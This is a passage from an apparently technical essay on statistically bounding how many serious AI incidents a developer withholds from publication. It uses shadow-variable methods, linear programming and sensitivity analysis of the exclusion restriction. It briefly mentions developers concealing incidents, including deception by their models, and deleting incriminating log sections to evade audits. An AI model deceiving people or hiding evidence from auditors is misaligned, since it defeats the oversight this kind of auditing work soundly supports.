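| Undisclosed | 17 | 14 | 31 |

The equations again give a reporting rate of 20%. But suppose the developer says it published every serious incident. If that is true, all 31 undisclosed incidents were minor, and the developer published 5 of 22 minor incidents with a high mark and 10 of 24 with a low one. Under the exclusion restriction, these shares should differ only by chance, which could easily produce a gap of this size with so few incidents. At the other extreme, if all 31 were serious, the developer published 3 of 20 serious incidents with a high mark and 1 of 15 with a low one, which is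 also compatible with chance.

A valid 95% confidence set therefore runs from 11.4% to 100%, the same range as without the marks. The ordinary formula would put the upper limit at about 48%, and an analyst using it would conclude that the developer had withheld more than half of its serious incidents. With 1,000 incidents, the two comparisons would be 100 of 440 against 200 of 480, and 60 of 400 against 20 of 300, and chance could not plausibly explain either gap.

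Bücker shows that when the outcome has only two levels, relevance must exceed roughly one over the square root of the number of observations, which is about 0.14 for 50 incidents and 0.03 for 1,000. Passing this threshold is not always enough, because the marks in the running example have a correlation of 0.41 with severity and the small register still can't narrow the range. A test of relevance among the published incidents gives a better warning here. Its score is about 45 for the large register and about 2 for the small one, and the conventional minimum is 10.

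A large register doesn't help much if the tool is barely better than chance. Suppose it gave a high mark to 52.5% of the 400 serious incidents and 48.3% of the 600 minor ones. The data would again be compatible with any reporting rate from 11.4% to 100%. The analyst would need about 10,000 incidents to refute a false claim of full disclosure.

If severity is a continuous score, the weights can become so large that the computer has to stop searching before reaching the true edge of the set. It then returns a bounded interval that looks like a real result. In Bücker's example, a sample a thousand times larger extends the search by only about one unit, so an analyst should always record why the search ended. With two levels of severity, the weights stay manageable, and the set is visibly unbounded when the data contain little information.

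### Too few values: the linear programs

Completeness fails if the rating has fewer values than severity has levels. Chen and colleagues use the term "weak shadow variable" for a variable that satisfies the exclusion restriction but may fail completeness. They find the smallest and largest values of the quantity they want to know across all the disclosure probabilities that fit the data, instead of solving for those probabilities.

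The earlier example with 30 published grave incidents and 50 published serious ones shows how this works. As before, each published grave, serious or minor incident stands for c, a or b incidents, and the equations are

20c + 40a + 100b = 500 and
10c + 10a + 200b = 500.

Also, c, a and b must each be at least 1. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second leaves 30c + 70a = 500. The register contains 30c grave and 50a serious incidents, for a total of 30c + 50a = 500 − 20a. This total is largest, at 480, when a is 1, and smallest, at about 366, when c is 1 and a is about 6.7. The developer published 80 of these incidents, so its reporting rate for the two groups together was between 16.7% and 21.9%.

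Linear programming finds the largest and smallest values a sum can take under equations and minimum values like these. A computer can do it quickly, even with many ratings and severity levels.

| Reporting rate | Without the marks | With the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and serious incidents together | 11.4% to 100% | 16.7% to 21.9% |
| Grave incidents alone | 4.6% to 100% | 7.0% to 100% |

The marks narrow the range of possible values for the combined rate a great deal, but they barely narrow it for the rate of grave incidents. If grave and serious incidents were equally likely to get a high mark, the data could even determine their combined total without determining how many were grave. *Identification and estimation of nonignorable missing outcome mean* (2021) gives a general condition under which a shadow variable identifies an average without identifying the full distribution. An analyst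 should therefore decide which quantity matters before rejecting a rating for having too few values.

With real data, sampling error can make the equations inconsistent, so Chen and colleagues allow small violations and penalise them. They also warn against the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. In one of their simulations, an upper confidence bound that should have held 90% of the time held only 82%. Drawing much smaller subsamples brought the figure close to 90%.

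### Why customer ratings are an easier case

Chen and colleagues applied the method to the 3,300 conversations from JD.com, hiding some of the human ratings based on whether simulated customers decided to respond. Without any auxiliary variable, the range for the average rating was 2.05 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5. Using language-model scores as weak shadow variables narrowed it to 0.23 points, a reduction of about 89%. The reduction was between 85% and 92% for every combination of scoring model and response-simulating model.

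Yes-or-no questions gave the narrowest ranges, 0.16 points on average, although a variable with two values can never be complete for five ratings. The midpoints of the ranges were off by only 0.06 points on average, but midpoints need not be this accurate in general. In a separate simulation by the same researchers, the range was 3.89 to 4.13 and the true average was 3.90, almost at the lower end.

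The experiment shows that a crude score can be very informative, but customer ratings are easier to study than AI incidents. About 91% of the conversations had a rating of 3 or 4, and only two had the lowest rating. Misjudging a few of the worst cases would hardly change the estimate of the average customer rating, but it could determine the estimate of the reporting rate for grave incidents.

The customers also decided separately, so each customer's habits affected only one rating. A developer decides on all of its incidents, and one instruction from management could change how it treats every incident with a certain feature. If the rating reflects that feature, the exclusion restriction fails for the whole register.

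### Allowing a small violation

The exclusion restriction may hold only approximately. Let k be the developer's disclosure rate for high-mark serious incidents divided by its disclosure rate for low-mark ones. The restriction requires k = 1. An analyst who doubts this can recalculate the reporting rate from the same published counts using other values of k.

Let a now be the number of serious incidents that each published low-mark one stands for. Each published high-mark one then stands for a/k. If the mark has no effect on the disclosure of minor incidents, the equations are

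60a/k + 100b = 500 and
20a + 200b = 500.

Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives (120/k − 20)a = 500, so a = 25k/(6 − k). The register therefore contains

60a/k + 20a = 500(3 + k)/(6 − k)

serious incidents, and since the developer published 80 of them,

reporting rate = 0.16 × (6 − k)/(3 + k).

| k | Serious incidents | Share of minor incidents disclosed | Reporting rate for serious incidents |
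|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 318 | 44% | 25.1% |
| 0.8 | 365 | 47% | 21.9% |
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 20.0% |
| 1.25 | 447 | 54% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 625 | 80% | 12.8% |

All five rows fit the published counts perfectly, so we can't tell from the data which is right. But the range from 12.8% to 25.1% is far narrower than the 11.4% to 100% that holds without any assumption, even though the narrower range allows for the developer treating the two groups of serious incidents very differently.

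The data also limit k. If k were above 2.25, the developer would have disclosed more than 100% of its high-mark minor incidents, and if k were below about 0.23, more than 100% of its low-mark serious ones. The reporting rate is 11.4% at the upper limit and 28.6% at the lower, so an analyst who knew nothing about k could still conclude that the developer had published at most 28.6% of its serious incidents.

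This upper limit depends on the mark having no effect on the disclosure of minor incidents. Chen and colleagues give a more general calculation, which allows violations at every level of severity. For each severity, they compare the odds of non-disclosure at each mark with the overall odds at that severity, and assume that the two differ by no more than a certain factor. Linear programming then gives the range. For the running example, it is:

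| Largest factor allowed | Reporting rate for serious incidents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.1 | 18% to 22% |
| 1.25 | 16% to 27% |
| 1.5 | 14% to 47% |
| 2 | 11.4% to 100% |

With a factor of 1.5, for example, the developer could have published 44% of its high-mark serious incidents and 57% of its low-mark serious ones, along with 27% of its high-mark minor incidents and 43% of its low-mark minor ones. The published counts would be the same, but its reporting rate would be 47%. A developer that avoids publishing high-mark incidents, whether serious or minor, can therefore look much more secretive about serious incidents than it is. The analysis in k alone would miss this possibility.

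Small violations also shift the estimate more when relevance is weak. With the tool that was barely better than chance, the estimated reporting rate is 26% if k = 0.95 and 14% if k = 1.05. A 5% difference in the treatment of serious incidents shifts the estimate about as much as a twofold difference does with the better marks.

### Defending a range for k

The direction of the violation is often easier to defend than its size. If high-mark incidents have more victims who might complain, or if the developer's own monitors notice them more easily, k is probably above 1. Fuller logs for published incidents also raise k. If k is at least 1 and minor incidents are unaffected, the reporting rate is at most 20%. That bound is precise enough for a regulator that wants to establish widespread concealment. But k could be below 1 if a developer is especially reluctant to publish deception by its models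 and those incidents tend to get high marks.

An evaluator could measure some causes of a violation directly. To study incomplete logs, the evaluator could take the full logs of published incidents, cut them to the length typical of unpublished ones, and have a second rater score them. Suppose the share of serious incidents with a high rating fell from 75% to 65%. If undisclosed serious incidents had lost the same amount of evidence, k would be about 1.5 in the running example. This experiment would not detect a developer that had deleted the most incriminating part of a log and kept the rest.

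Chen and colleagues suggest using the gaps in response rates from their experiment, all below 4.5 percentage points, as a rough scale. A gap of that size around a disclosure rate of 20% would put k at about 0.8 or 1.25, and the reporting rate between 17.9% and 21.9%. But an analyst would need a separate reason to believe that a developer's decisions depended on the rating as little as the simulated customers' decisions did.

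A random audit of another period could reveal k, because the auditor would know the severity of every sampled incident. But with the running example's disclosure rates, an audit that found 50 serious incidents would estimate k only to within a factor of about 3.6 in either direction, which hardly improves on the limits the published counts already impose. The same audit would estimate the reporting rate itself to within about 11 percentage points, so using it to calibrate k would waste most of its value.

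### Reporting the result

Bücker's reanalysis of the German bank's loans is a model for presenting results of this kind. Bücker examined how far acceptance could depend on the unseen outcome before each conclusion about the scorecard changed. Among existing customers, nine coefficients were statistically significant when Bücker used only accepted applicants. The largest dependence considered allowed a good applicant to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same recorded characteristics. Under that assumption, five of the nine estimates kept their sign throughout the possible range, but only one did after allowing for sampling error.

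An analyst of AI incidents could likewise report the assumption about the violation, the range that follows from it, and the smallest violation that would overturn the conclusion. In the running example, the conclusion might be that the developer published fewer than half of its serious incidents. If the mark affects only the disclosure of serious incidents, no value of k overturns this conclusion. If the mark can affect minor incidents too, a factor of about 1.52 is enough to overturn it. The conclusion that the developer was less likely to publish serious incidents than minor ones fails at a smaller factor, about 1.42. The stronger claim that it published less than a quarter of its serious incidents fails if k is below 0.51, even if minor incidents are unaffected.

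The range should also include sampling error. For k between 0.8 and 1.25, the reporting rate lies between 17.9% and 21.9% if the analyst treats the published proportions as exact. If the 1,000 incidents are a sample from a longer run, the approximate 95% range widens to 13% to 31%. Sampling error then adds more uncertainty than doubt about the exclusion restriction does, so a longer register would narrow the range more than a better argument about k would.

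The analyst should choose the range for k before calculating the reporting rate. Otherwise, a developer and its critics could see the rate each value gives, and then the developer could argue for values below 1 and the critics for values above 1.
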